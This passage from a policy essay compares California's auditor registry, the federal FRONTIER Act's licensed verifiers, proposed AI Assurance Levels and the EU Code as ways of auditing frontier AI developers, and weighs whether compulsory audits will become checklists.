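The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. An analysis of an earlier draft, the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), describes minimum standards for audits under any state statute. The two laws therefore regulate auditors without creating a new duty to be audited. BSA reasonably argues that few settled standards exist for such auditors to follow, but a voluntary scheme with more than a year of preparation seems a fairly undemanding way to develop some.

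### The federal bill: judging whether the rules are good enough

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It takes up one part of the Great American AI Act, a larger draft they had already released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. On 9 September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

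The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has two levels of scrutiny. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The wording is close to Illinois's, but the auditor would also get access to staff and systems. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

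These thresholds are a rough form of proportionality. A company that raises billions and trains a dangerous model but has not yet sold anything would fall below the revenue threshold. The Illinois threshold has the same flaw.

The licensed verifier would judge whether a company's framework is adequate, including for models used only inside the company. This would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which a company can pass just by keeping undemanding promises. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is awkward for a technical evaluator to judge, since they may be able to estimate how often a safeguard fails but have no special knowledge of how much risk is worth taking for a new medicine.

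At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. Several companies could edit their private evaluators' findings. The report would have to include any material limit on the verifier's access. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. The bill doesn't directly order the developer to carry out every recommendation, though later regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

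Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. In 2026, no law required CAISI's findings to lead to such a decision.

The bill would also require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair. A lenient verifier could therefore lose its whole business. However, the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection should make it easier to recruit verifiers, but it leaves much of the job of disciplining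 them to the licensing authority.

That authority would be an under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary. If a federal or participating state law officer objected that a company had removed too much from a public report, the under secretary would rule on the objection. This is close to the independent referee that private evaluation contracts lack, except that the verifier can't start a review and the under secretary answers to a politician. The White House's treatment of the American testing centre is a good reason to want more distance from politicians. The bill provides a little through fixed grounds for revoking a licence, expert panels, and a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry.

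### Four levels of confidence

An audit's value to a reader depends on how much the auditors checked and how much they took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Suppose a developer claims that filters protect all its models from requests for help with biological weapons. The levels would support different conclusions about that claim:

- AAL-1 represents the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly describe one system. A reader could conclude that the tested system's filters resisted their attacks, provided the company had supplied the right version and described it accurately.
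- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. They might use internal records and staff interviews to find out whether the filters are also on for employees. A reader could then draw some conclusions about the company's practices as well as the one system.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. A reader would have to trust the company much less, but could not yet exclude a skilled deception.
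- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out any deception large enough to matter. A reader could rely on their conclusion even if the company had tried to mislead them.

(The filter example is an illustration and doesn't come from the proposal.)

The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. The Hugging Face investigation shows part of the difficulty. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so it had to accept the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

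The levels measure confidence in an audit, whereas the biosafety levels that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a pattern reflect danger. A very dangerous model could have only an AAL-1 audit, so scrutiny is proportionate only if the audit level is matched to the model's danger. The proposal recommends that frontier developers in general start at AAL-1 and that the leading few aim to reach AAL-2 soon. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would probably work at something like AAL-2, since they could question staff and examine the whole company.

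*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit suits slow-moving matters, such as who has authority to stop a release, but is much less informative about a model released a month after the audit. The proposal would therefore combine periodic audits with reviews after major releases and automatic monitoring. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would do this auditing, so they stand to benefit from demand for it, though that doesn't make the levels less useful to a reader.

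Readers can judge the strength of an audit only if the report discloses how the auditors worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every report state the scope, the level of assurance and the reasoning behind its conclusions. Illinois requires disclosure of the auditors' names, methods, conflicts of interest and the kind of information they reviewed. The EU Code suggests ways to show that a test is sound, such as describing how its conditions differ from real use and keeping test questions out of the training data. Neither the Illinois text nor the federal bill expressly requires auditors to state how many hours they worked or how long they had the final version of a model, so readers may find it hard to tell a short test from a long one.

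### Whether compulsory audits turn into checklists

Making audits compulsory may also make them worse. Once the law requires every company to pass, companies want to know exactly what passing involves and auditors want a defence if something goes wrong, and a fixed list of tests gives them both. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and Anderljung and colleagues partly blamed formulaic standards for the failure to catch Enron.

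Illinois's law seems the most exposed to this problem. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run one multiple-choice biology test before each release. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test and report full compliance, even if the model has since learned to guide a novice through laboratory work that the questions don't cover. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for frontier AI, so auditors may borrow procedures designed for company accounts.

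One reply is that a law can set the objective and leave the method open. The EU Code does this by requiring evaluators to draw out at least as much ability from a model as the relevant criminals could. If those criminals could realistically fine-tune the model, testing it only with prompts doesn't meet this requirement, even though the Code doesn't make fine-tuning compulsory in every case. The Code also repeatedly calls for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best common practice, so the duty should grow as methods improve. Of these texts, the Code comes closest to requiring a searching attitude.

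The FRONTIER Act would apply the same idea to the verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own tests and a plan for keeping them current, and could lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this flexibility one of the bill's main strengths because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law. The Zero Energy cyber range supports his point. UK AISI expected it to last much longer than it did, and a law that had named it as the required test in 2026 would have been out of date before most companies could comply.

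Open methods have drawbacks, though. The official who approves them needs enough expertise to recognise a weak proposal, and developers could choose the licensed verifier with the least demanding method. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a public "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron. This body would need to repeat some of the tests itself, because a report can be well written even when the examination was superficial.

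Vague duties are also hard to enforce. A regulator can easily show that evaluators had four days instead of 20, but might spend months arguing about whether their access was "adequate". It therefore makes sense to leave the choice of tests open and set firm minimums for what developers have tended to restrict, such as days with the final model, access to a helpful-only version and the right to publish. A company could still treat those minimums as a checklist, but meeting them would at least give evaluators the means to look for something new.
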